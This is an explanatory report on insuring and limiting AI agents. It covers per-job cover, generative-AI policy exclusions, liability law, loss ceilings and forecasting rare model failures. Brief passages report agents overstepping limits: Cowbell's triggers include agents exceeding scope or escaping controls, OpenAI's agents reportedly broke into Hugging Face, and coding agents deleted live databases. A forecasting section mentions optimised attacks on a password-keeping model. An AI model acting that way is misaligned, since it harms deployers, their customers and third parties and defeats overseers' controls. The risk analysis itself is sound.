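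Insurers may be overestimating how well their customers manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so the gap is suggestive at most.

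### The Agentic Risk Standard

Insurance can cover a single job instead of a whole year. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which attaches protection to each job an agent does for a user. The standard specifies who holds the money, when it moves and who pays after a failure, but leaves pricing the risk to the underwriter, who takes on the loss for a fee.

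If the user risks only the fee, for example when an agent makes a slide deck, the standard uses escrow. A third party holds the fee, pays it to the company running the agent if the work passes an agreed check, and otherwise returns it to the user.

Escrow isn't enough if the agent has to handle the user's money before anyone can check the result. In Hua and colleagues' example, a user, Andy, wants an agent to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars. The agent's operator negotiates a 2-dollar fee, which goes into escrow. An underwriter offers to cover the 10 dollars for a 20-cent premium if the operator deposits 1 dollar as collateral. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the operator can lose the collateral, and the underwriter pays Andy's claim up to the policy limit. If the operator refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if Andy agrees to bear the whole risk.

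Collateral reduces moral hazard by making the operator share the loss. It also reduces the premium. In Hua and colleagues' simulation, the premium is

p × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

where p is the estimated chance of failure, M the money at risk, D the collateral and λ the underwriter's markup. On a 100-dollar job with a 15 percent chance of failure and 40 dollars of collateral, the fair premium is 9 dollars. A markup of 60 percent raises it to 14.40 dollars.

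The simulation ran 5,000 jobs. The typical amount at risk was about 55 dollars, with a few much larger amounts, and the failure rate averaged 15 percent. Each user estimated the operator's failure rate from 100 past jobs and bought cover if the expected loss exceeded the premium. Operators posted the required collateral 90 percent of the time when it was negligible and less often as it rose, down to 10 percent when it equalled the full amount at risk. If an operator refused, half the users went ahead without cover.

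With no markup and perfect estimates of risk, 44.6 percent of users chose cover and users' losses fell by 61 percent, but the underwriter finished 1,412 dollars in debt. A 10 percent markup left it with 3,419 dollars and a 60 percent markup with 9,431. At a 100 percent markup, only 12.6 percent of users chose cover and losses fell by only 24 percent. The collateral requirement also prevented between 12 and 23 percent of failures, because some risky jobs never went ahead.

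These reductions exclude the premiums users paid. With a fair premium, users as a group pay the underwriter, on average, as much as it pays them. Their net gain comes from the operators' collateral and from risky jobs that didn't happen. Individual users also gain protection from a large loss.

Hua and colleagues rightly conclude that a markup is necessary, but they base this on the underwriter's debt in a single run, which is weak evidence. An underwriter charging fair premiums breaks even on average, so it will often finish a run slightly in debt by chance. Better support comes from Pham's result that such an insurer is certain to be ruined eventually.

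Mistakes in estimating risk did far more damage. When the underwriter missed every risky job and never raised a false alarm, 82 percent of users chose the very cheap cover and the underwriter finished $67,483 in debt. Users' losses fell by up to 91 percent in this part of the experiment, but a real underwriter offering such a popular policy would run out of money before paying all the claims.

The simulated jobs fail independently, so the results don't show whether the underwriter would survive a faulty update that hit many agents at once. The split between fees and funds also misses some large losses. Hua and colleagues treat tax filing as a job that risks only the fee, but also note that a filing error can bring penalties and audits. A migration agent handles no money but could still cause a 100,000-dollar loss, and returning its fee would barely reduce that. Hua and colleagues think the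 standard would be easy to extend to data and other assets, but the value of those assets depends heavily on context.

### The generative AI exclusions

Many businesses already have some insurance against AI losses without having asked for it. Lyons explains that older policies often cover these losses because they don't mention AI. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". Insurers never charged for the risk, and some are now removing the coverage.

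In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for liability policies. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the insurance agents' association Big "I", explains what coverage each one removes.

| Form | Policy it changes | Claims it removes |
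|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes libel and some copyright claims. The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", which describes any agent built on a language model. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, uses a single sentence to exclude injury "arising out of" generative AI. It makes no exception for a deployer that kept its agent under tight limits.

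Nobody seems to know how many insurers have adopted the forms. Joe Lam, who helped write them at ISO's parent company Verisk, had no figure when he spoke to Insurance Journal for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, has seen more insurers file to use them and expects rapid adoption, but thinks some will charge extra for AI risk instead. The co-founder of Testudo, which offers separate AI cover and would benefit from widespread exclusions, predicted that 95 percent of insurers would adopt them immediately.

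The insurer Berkley has gone further with an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". The exclusion applies to policies for directors' liability, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. If a bookkeeping firm's professional insurance has this exclusion, it might not cover an error in a tax return that an agent prepared.

The ISO forms matter less for losses that agents cause their own deployers. General liability insurance mainly pays other people's claims against the deployer, so it wouldn't normally cover a payment that the deployer's agent sent to the wrong supplier. It also generally doesn't count electronic data as tangible property, so it offers little cover for a failed data migration even without an AI exclusion.

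### Policies for small firms

HSB, a specialty insurer owned by Munich Re, introduced AI liability insurance for small and mid-sized businesses in March 2026. HSB presents it as filling the gap left by the ISO exclusions. The policy covers injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury that a business causes through its use of AI. IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* reports that the policy pays for legal defence, settlements and court judgments. In one example from HSB's announcement, a retailer's employee uses a chatbot to write installation instructions for a dishwasher, which then floods a customer's home. HSB sells the cover through other insurers, which add it to their business policies once regulators approve.

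Cowbell, a cyber insurer, has designed a policy specifically for agents, which will be available to small and mid-sized US businesses from 1 January 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists the events that can trigger it, including an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval, giving inaccurate output or escaping established controls. The policy can then pay for claims by others and for the deployer's own losses.

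| Loss | HSB | Cowbell |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to a customer or damage to their property | Covered | Covered |
| Copyright claim | Covered | Covered |
| Money the agent sent to the wrong place | Not listed | Covered if the deployer can't recover it and the cause was manipulation, an unapproved action or a control failure |
| Usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop | Not listed | Covered if unauthorised |
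| Usage charges run up by thieves with stolen credentials | Not listed | Covered |
| Investigating and containing an incident | Not listed | Covered |
| Regulators' fines | Not listed | Some, where the law permits |
| Public limits and prices | None | None |

The table shows what the companies advertise. Individual claims will depend on the policies' exact terms.

Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, describes three of Cowbell's example claims. In one, an accounts agent misreads approval records and pays for cancelled orders, and a supplier goes into liquidation before the business can recover its money. In another, an agent that prepares quotes gets stuck in a loop and keeps launching more agents, while weak spending controls let the charges mount. In the third, a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns using outdated rates, and the clients sue over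 the penalties. The third case shows why escrow for the fee wouldn't be enough.

Cowbell will sell the policy on a non-admitted basis, so state regulators don't approve its terms and prices in the usual way. If a non-admitted insurer fails, its customers generally can't turn to a state guaranty fund, which is a disadvantage for a deployer worried that one faulty update could produce thousands of claims.

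Without public limits, a small deployer can't tell in advance whether either policy would cover a 100,000-dollar loss. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Cowbell's Prime One policy covers AI incidents and offers up to 10 million dollars, but only to organisations with yearly revenue between 250 million and 1 billion dollars.

Coalition, another cyber insurer, opposes moving AI into a separate policy. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) describes additions to Coalition's existing policies that explicitly cover some AI losses. One applies when an error in AI output makes a business liable while providing technology services to a customer. This comes closer to covering a failed migration than HSB's policy does, although the insurer and the deployer might still dispute whether deleting a record counts as output. Coalition's announcement gives no limits or prices.

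### Cover and authority together

Insurance increases a deployer's loss capacity but doesn't make it unlimited. If the small deployer had a policy that paid promptly up to 100,000 dollars, it could survive any covered loss below 160,000 dollars. An agent with access to every customer's records might cause a larger loss, so the deployer would still need a limit on the agent, though a much higher one than its own reserve would allow.

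Many policies also limit total payments over a year. If the 100,000 dollars were the limit for the whole year, the first failed migration would use it up and a second would ruin the deployer. If failures are independent, the chance of two or more in a year is about 0.5 percent, so insurance would reduce the risk of ruin from 9.5 percent to 0.5 percent. Capping each loss at 20,000 dollars would reduce it to 0.015 percent, and doing both would reduce it further if the deployer could afford to.

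Cowbell's policy depends more directly on limits, because an agent can't exceed its authorised scope or skip a required approval unless the deployer has set them. If an agent has permission to pay any invoice and pays a foolish one, the deployer may struggle to show that the payment was unapproved. When Cowbell assesses an application, it also considers what authority the customer's AI tools have, how the customer monitors them and what controls apply.

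But the policy can pay when those controls fail, including when a business doesn't enforce its own spending limits. This protects businesses against honest mistakes. It also gives them less reason to test whether the limits work, unless Cowbell checks the limits or charges more for poor ones.

Some companies want to provide the limits and the insurance together. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor its customers' agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). A provider that pays for failures has a strong reason to prevent them, but it may also block useful work because it doesn't receive the labour savings when an agent succeeds.

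Insurers have helped make new technology safer before. Trout and colleagues point to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with electrical hazards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives a less optimistic account, with examples of insurers that failed to control moral hazard or helped customers avoid responsibility for harm.

Premiums could encourage deployers to set sensible limits without anyone imposing them. If an insurer charged the small deployer 15,000 dollars a year for an agent that deleted records freely and 5,000 dollars for one that deleted only records with a tested backup, the owners could compare the 10,000-dollar saving with the cost of the backups. There are no published prices for HSB's or Cowbell's policies, so the owners can't use them to make this comparison.

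## The case for sizing authority to harm done to others

When a small deployer's agent destroys customers' records, the customers bear any part of the loss the deployer can't pay, even though they didn't choose the agent and don't benefit from the labour it saves. Critics object that loss capacity is the wrong measure in such cases because it covers only what the deployer can bear. They think an agent's authority should depend on the harm it could do to customers and strangers, regardless of the deployer's finances.

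### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms that can't pay for all the harm they may cause. Someone with assets of 30,000 dollars loses no more from a court judgment of 100,000 dollars than from one of 30,000. Such people tend to take too little care, and they also take up risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay in full.

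Suppose a firm has $60,000, and its agent has a 10 percent chance each year of causing customers $400,000 of harm. A precaution costing $5,000 a year, such as keeping tested backups, would cut that chance to 5 percent.

| Yearly average | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 40,000 dollars | 20,000 dollars | 20,000 dollars |
| Harm the firm pays for | 6,000 dollars | 3,000 dollars | 3,000 dollars |

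The precaution saves society four times its cost, but the firm would spend 5,000 dollars to save itself only 3,000, so it declines. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had assets of at least 100,000 dollars.

The firm may also be wrong to use the agent at all. If the agent saves it 10,000 dollars a year in labour, the firm comes out 4,000 dollars ahead on average, while the agent does 40,000 dollars of harm.

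These figures assume strict liability, under which the firm owes compensation whenever its agent causes harm, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it owes compensation only if it failed to take reasonable care. The firm would then buy the precaution, because spending 5,000 dollars would remove all 6,000 dollars of its expected liability. Shavell concludes that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence for this reason. MacMinn (2002) argues in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that the comparison depends on whether care requires money or only effort, but in this example the firm takes more care under negligence either way. However, a negligence rule doesn't stop the firm from using the agent. After paying for backups, it would still gain 5,000 dollars a year and owe nothing for the remaining 20,000 dollars of average harm.

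Owners with a valuable business have more reason to be careful, so the problem is worst for owners with little to lose. If owners value their business at 500,000 dollars on top of its 60,000-dollar reserve, the precaution saves them 5 percent of 560,000 dollars, or 28,000 dollars a year on average.

### Limited liability

The owners of a limited company can lose what they put into it, but creditors usually can't take their homes. This can make bad gambles attractive to them. Suppose the owners have put 60,000 dollars into a firm, and its agent's project has an even chance of earning the firm 100,000 dollars or causing 400,000 dollars of harm. The project loses 150,000 dollars on average, but the owners either gain 100,000 dollars or lose their 60,000, so they gain 20,000 on average.

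A large company could give itself the same incentive by running the agent through a subsidiary that holds only $60,000. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay in such cases (known as "piercing the corporate veil"), but the parent may reasonably hope they won't.

Contracts can also shift losses to others. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* reports that AI providers often disclaim consequential damages, meaning losses that follow from a failure, such as a customer's lost sales. A deployer could put a similar clause in its own contracts. If the clause limited the deployer's total liability to 20,000 dollars, its worst loss would fall from 60,000 dollars to 20,000. If authority were sized to the deployer's loss capacity, the agent could then have more of it, even though it could still do 400,000 dollars of harm.

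### Deployers that can afford the harm

The large deployer has a loss capacity of 60 million dollars and could pay for 400,000 dollars of harm 150 times over, so its loss capacity gives it no reason to limit the agent's authority.

A deployer that was fully liable for harm to others would pay 5,000 dollars for backups to avoid 20,000 dollars of expected compensation. But many victims never find out what caused their loss, or decide that the sum is too small to sue over. Compensation can also come too late. A customer that loses 50,000 dollars but can absorb only 30,000 could close before the case is settled.

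Some harms are wrong to impose even if the deployer pays for them. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could presumably afford to repair any damage, but that gave it no right to impose a risk that Hugging Face had not agreed to bear.

### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

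A government could require firms to hold minimum assets before they use agents for risky work. In the example, a minimum of 100,000 dollars is enough to make the precaution worthwhile under strict liability. Shavell (2005) proves in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm, here 400,000 dollars, because a higher one shuts out too many useful firms.

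Even the best minimum excludes some firms whose use of the agent would do more good than harm. Suppose the firm with 60,000 dollars saved 50,000 dollars a year by using the agent. The savings would exceed the average harm of 40,000 dollars even without backups, so society as a whole would gain from letting the firm use the agent, although its customers would need some other protection.

Compulsory insurance lets small firms stay in business and provides money for their victims. Few firms would buy full cover voluntarily, because most of the premium would pay for harm that they would otherwise leave to their customers. For a firm without backups, a fair premium for 400,000 dollars of cover would be 40,000 dollars a year, and 34,000 of that would pay for such harm.

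The effect on care depends on what the insurer can observe. If it can verify the backups, it can lower the premium from 40,000 to 20,000 dollars for a firm that keeps them, and the firm will spend the 5,000 dollars they require. A firm whose agent saves only 10,000 dollars a year will stop using it, which is the right result. If the insurer can't verify the backups, moral hazard returns. A firm with 150,000 dollars, which would have paid for backups when uninsured, now has no financial reason to keep them. Shavell finds that a minimum-asset rule can work better than compulsory insurance in that case. A government that required insurance would also need insurers willing to sell it, and some are now excluding AI from their policies.

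Both measures are harder to justify when the victims are the firm's own customers. Shavell argues that customers who know a service is risky will pay less for it, so the firm already has a reason to make it safer. But a customer choosing between two data-migration firms can rarely find out what each firm's agents are allowed to delete. Strangers such as Hugging Face buy nothing from the firm, so they can't bargain over the price.

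### Liability for the model's provider

A provider usually has far more money than a small deployer, so making it liable would put more assets at stake. It can also improve the model for every customer at once. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. They also warn that a party may end up responsible for harm it could not reasonably have prevented.

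Shavell finds that making a second party liable improves care most clearly when that party can observe the first party's precautions. A provider can test its model, but it generally can't see whether a deployer keeps backups. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* points out that the same model can be harmless in a test environment, costly in a migration and catastrophic in a regulated financial process. If a provider charged every deployer the same price to cover these losses, careful deployers would subsidise careless ones. The provider might instead refuse to serve small firms, or keep less capital in the company that carries the liability.

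A narrower rule could cover only harms that providers are well placed to prevent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has raised the idea of liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

Regulators could also limit agents' authority directly, for example by banning agents from deleting customers' data without a tested backup. Such a rule binds rich and poor deployers alike. But the regulator has to know which precautions are worth their cost, and a firm that complies still doesn't pay for the harm that remains.

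### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Courts have begun to decide who pays when an automated system misleads a customer. One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, didn't allow applications after travel.

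Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the idea. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, which covered the 650.88-dollar difference between the fares, plus interest and fees.

The decision makes it harder for a deployer to blame its software, but it doesn't establish that deployers must pay for everything their agents do. The tribunal found Air Canada liable because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A deployer that had tested its agent thoroughly might have won. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never submitted, so the tribunal didn't decide whether those terms would have protected it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT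 149*, a message to a mailing list for law academics, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It revises earlier rules and covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. According to the recitals, which explain the rules, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

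Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Harm from a defective agent | Covered by the directive |
|---|---|
| Physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a car used for both work and family trips | Yes |
| Loss of a family's photos that nobody can restore for free | Yes |
| Loss of a company's customer records | No |
| Loss of a self-employed person's business files | No |
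| Money sent to the wrong account | No |

Most of the losses in the migration example are losses of business data, so the directive doesn't cover them. Hugging Face couldn't claim under it either, because it is a company. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French trade press, contrasts the directive with JPMorgan Chase's warning to customers in October 2026 that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details and it lost their money.

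The directive mainly places liability on the company that makes the agent or sells it under its own brand. A deployer that builds an agent for its own use can also count as a manufacturer, but one that only uses another company's agent generally doesn't. Its customers may still have a claim under national contract or negligence law.

Under the directive, manufacturers can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person, but they can still run out of money. Member states may then use or create compensation schemes for the victims. They don't have to, so the judgment-proof problem remains for small manufacturers.

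Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law, and at least one was running late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed debate to recent incidents with agents, including harm during testing. The Product Liability Directive is poorly suited to harm during testing, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had not put the product on the market or into service.

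### A second limit on authority

Defenders of loss capacity can accept most of these criticisms and reply that loss capacity limits what a prudent deployer would risk, while duties to other people set a separate limit. The lower of the two limits then determines what the agent may do.

Suppose both deployers in the migration example accept a duty not to let an agent destroy customers' records that nobody could restore.

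| Action without approval | Small deployer | Large deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Delete its own sales archive, worth 80,000 dollars | Forbidden by loss capacity | Allowed |
| Delete customers' records without a backup, risking 400,000 dollars | Forbidden by both limits | Forbidden by the duty to customers |
| Delete customers' records with a tested backup, risking 5,000 dollars | Allowed | Allowed |

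The reply works well for small deployers if they count all the harm an agent could do, not just the part they would have to pay for. A firm that keeps total possible harm below 60,000 dollars can compensate everyone, so it is not judgment-proof. The Financial Stability Board's definition of risk capacity also supports counting harm to others, since it includes a bank's obligations to its customers. The judgment-proof problem is then mainly a reason to doubt that small firms will apply the rule honestly when nobody makes them, because the losses they leave out would fall on other people.

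For a large deployer, loss capacity hardly matters, and the agent's authority depends almost entirely on the deployer's duty to others. The reply doesn't specify how strict that duty should be. The law gives only a partial answer, especially for business losses. A deployer could ask its customers to accept a stated risk in return for a lower price, but it can't make that bargain with strangers. It could also apply the idea of loss capacity to its customers, by trying to keep each one's possible loss below what that customer could survive, but it seldom knows their finances. Requiring a tested backup before every deletion is easier, because the deployer can check its own backups.

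## Whether the worst losses can be estimated

To avoid losses it can't survive, a deployer has to know how large a loss its agent could cause. Insurers need the size and probability of that loss to set a premium, and a firm that limits harm to its customers has to know how much harm is possible. The migration example assumes a loss of 100,000 dollars and a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, but a real deployer has to estimate both, usually before it has seen a serious failure.

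### A ceiling from access

The deployer can get one useful figure without estimating probabilities, by listing everything the agent's passwords and tools can reach and working out what it would cost to lose all of it. Suppose the small deployer holds records for 40 customers, and losing any one customer's records would cost it $100,000.

| What the agent can reach | Largest direct loss |
|---|---|
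| One customer's records | 100,000 dollars |
| All 40 customers' records, through a shared administrator login | 4 million dollars |
| A bank account with 90,000 dollars and a 30,000-dollar credit line | 120,000 dollars |
| The company's email account | No clear limit |

With the administrator login and the bank account, the agent has a loss ceiling of 4.12 million dollars, nearly 70 times the deployer's loss capacity. A loss of that size may be very unlikely, but the list shows which permissions to remove. Using a separate login for each migration lowers the ceiling by 3.9 million dollars. Moving the agent's payments to an account that holds 5,000 dollars, with no credit line, lowers it by another 115,000.

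Agents sometimes destroy everything within reach. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* cites incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents deleted a company's live database or wiped a user's home directory with a single command.

The estimated ceiling on losses is too low if the list of what the agent can access is incomplete, and an agent may find another password in a file it is allowed to read. Some items on the list also have no obvious price. A program that trades on credit can lose more than its account holds. Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 2012 when its automated trading system sent erroneous orders. An email can commit the firm to a bad contract or defame a stranger. For actions like these, the deployer can only price the scenarios it thinks of or have a person approve each action.

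### Counting failures

If an agent could cause a loss larger than its deployer can survive, the deployer needs to know how likely a large loss is. Counting past failures may not be enough to estimate this, because a good agent may not have had any.

Suppose the agent fails each task independently with probability p. The chance of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

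p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. With any higher rate, a clean record of that length would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

The migration deployer would need 750 clean migrations, nearly four years' work, to show that its agent fails less often than the break-even rate of 1 in 250. It would need 6,000, or 30 years' work, to support a failure rate of 1 in 2,000. One failure would raise the 6,000 to about 9,500.

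Even an agent that meets the standard will probably fail this test. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 2,000, it has only a 5 percent chance of completing 6,000 migrations without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 57,000.

Thirty small deployers could pool their records and reach 6,000 migrations in a year. A software company might run 6,000 test migrations on copied data much faster. Either method works only if the agent, its settings and the databases closely resemble the deployer's own. Counting migrations also can't show how large a failure that hasn't happened yet would be, because a clean record fits a worst loss of 100,000 dollars as well as one of 10 million.

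### Extreme value theory

Insurers have long had to estimate losses larger than any on record. Extreme value theory does this by extrapolating from the largest losses that have occurred. An analyst chooses a high threshold, ignores every loss below it, and fits a curve to the amounts by which the others exceed it. For most kinds of loss, these excesses follow a generalised Pareto distribution more and more closely as the threshold rises. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give its formula, in which the chance of an excess greater than x is

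(1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β is an amount of money. The shape parameter ξ determines how slowly the chance of very large losses shrinks as their size increases. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−x/β). The table shows the effect of ξ when β is 20,000 dollars.

| Shape ξ | Average excess | Chance of an excess above 1 million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 13,300 dollars | None, since no excess can pass 40,000 dollars |
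| 0 | 20,000 dollars | Practically none |
| 0.5 | 40,000 dollars | 0.15% |
| 0.9 | 200,000 dollars | 1.4% |
| 1 | Infinite | 2.0% |

The average is β/(1 − ξ) as long as ξ is below 1. At ξ = 1, the chance of a loss exceeding a very large amount roughly halves each time that amount doubles. Losses between 2 and 4 million dollars then add about as much to the average as losses between 1 and 2 million, and so do losses between 4 and 8 million. Every further doubling adds about the same amount again, so the average is infinite.

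No firm can lose an infinite amount of money, but Chen and Wang defend models with an infinite average loss because they fit many real losses better than the alternatives, and because the average of actual data may keep rising as more losses come in. Putting a ceiling on the loss makes the average finite, but the average then depends largely on the ceiling. With the scale parameter β at 20,000 dollars and the shape parameter ξ at 1.5, the average excess is about 129,000 dollars with a ceiling of 1 million dollars and about 743,000 dollars with a ceiling of 100 million.

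Values of ξ above 1 occur in practice. Chen and Wang cite an analysis of banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud, system failures and processing errors. In six of eight business lines, the estimated ξ implied an infinite average loss, though the result was statistically significant in only two. Studies of cyber losses estimate ξ at about 1.4 to 1.7. If those estimates are right, an insurer can't rely on the law of large numbers to steady its average claim, because the standard law requires a finite average.

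*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion for another database of cyber losses, finding that the average loss is most probably finite. But a standard estimate in the same paper puts ξ at 0.96, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.37. The average is infinite when ξ is 1 or more, so the interval includes both possibilities.

### The losses on record

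Analysts often estimate the worst losses from the largest 1 to 5 percent of recorded losses, so a database of 1,000 losses would provide only 10 to 50 useful ones. No such database exists for AI agents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks that went well.

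*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* reports that there is no history of settled insurance claims for AI agents yet. It uses 31 public losses, most of which did not involve an AI agent, as a rough guide to scale. They range from the $812 that Air Canada paid over its chatbot to a projected $2.3 billion from the cyberattack on Change Healthcare.

Past losses may also be too small to guide estimates of the worst ones. Trout and colleagues think that incidents are becoming rarer per unit of AI use while the largest losses grow. They contrast the Air Canada case with a lawsuit in which Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, blames false claims in Google's AI search results for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. A few prominent cases are weak evidence of a trend, and a sum claimed in a lawsuit is not a proven loss. Still, it is plausible that the largest losses are growing,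 since businesses are giving AI more consequential work.

Cyber insurers have had similar trouble with poor data. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) notes that some researchers therefore advise against fitting models to past losses and prefer scenario analysis, in which experts describe possible events and estimate their cost. A deployer does a simple version of this when it prices everything its agent can reach.

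### How bank regulators gave up on internal models

Banks have much better loss data than agent deployers, and for years regulators let some banks use their own statistical models to set capital for operational risk. In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed ending this practice. Euromoney's *What is operational risk and how was it addressed?* quotes the committee's complaints about the models' "inherent complexity" and the "lack of comparability" between banks. The committee finalised a replacement in December 2017, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*.

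The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, effective since January 2023, starts from the bank's size. It multiplies a measure of business volume by 12 percent up to 1 billion euros, 15 percent from there to 30 billion, and 18 percent above that. A bank with a volume of 2 billion euros gets a base figure of 120 + 150, or 270 million euros. The formula then adjusts the base for the bank's own losses:

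capital = base × ln(e − 1 + (15 × average yearly loss / base)^0.8)

The average covers ten years. If this bank lost 18 million euros a year, the multiplier would be 1 and its capital would be 270 million. If its losses doubled to 36 million a year, its capital would rise by only 24 percent, to about 335 million.

For banks with a volume of 1 billion euros or less, the formula leaves out the bank's own losses unless the national supervisor decides otherwise. By default, their capital therefore depends only on their size, much as a small deployer might set its reserve by what its agent can reach. A supervisor may also leave out these losses for every bank in its country.

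The committee wanted figures it could compare across banks, which a deployer making its own decision doesn't need, so the change doesn't prove that rare losses can't be modelled. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reports that banks planned to keep their models for the part of their capital that supervisors set bank by bank. But the Basel experience suggests caution about a precise tail estimate based on one firm's history. The Basel Committee considers loss data most relevant when they are clearly linked to a bank's current activities and technology. Ten years of bank data may meet that standard, but a deployer's data could become less relevant within months if its agent moves to a different model.

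### Extrapolating from tests

A developer can test a model far more than a deployer can, but a popular model may still handle more requests in a day than in all its tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at that larger scale. A model's answer to the same prompt varies from run to run, so a prompt that has only produced safe answers may still have a small chance p of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues could calculate p for a specified answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

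One forecasting method converts each prompt's probability of producing a harmful output, p, into a score, −ln(−ln p). It then plots the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of how rare prompts with scores that high are. The points often fall near a straight line, and extending that line gives a forecast of p for the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a p of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a p of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

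Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, mainly with prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 percent were that close and 34 percent were too low. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, with smaller errors.

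An estimate within a factor of ten is good for this kind of forecast, but an error that large is serious for an insurer. If the migration agent fails once in 2,000 times and the insurer estimates once in 20,000, the insurer will calculate a fair premium of 1,000 dollars a year for cover that costs it an average of 10,000 dollars a year.

The method did worse on real users' prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply to a toxic prompt with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Much of the difference may be because Jones and colleagues had generated the prompts for each substance in a uniform way, while real users' prompts are more varied.

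Schwarzer and Niekum give two reasons why a forecast can be too low. The risk may grow faster than the straight line as prompts become rarer, or the test may lack a rare kind of prompt that appears in real use. They demonstrate the second problem with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks make up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. If ordinary prompts carry no information about these attacks, no formula can forecast their effect from a test that lacks them.

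The proposed remedy is to train the model until its worst failures fall on the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and about 3 on the toxic prompts. The trained models had up to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, which few deployers could retrain.

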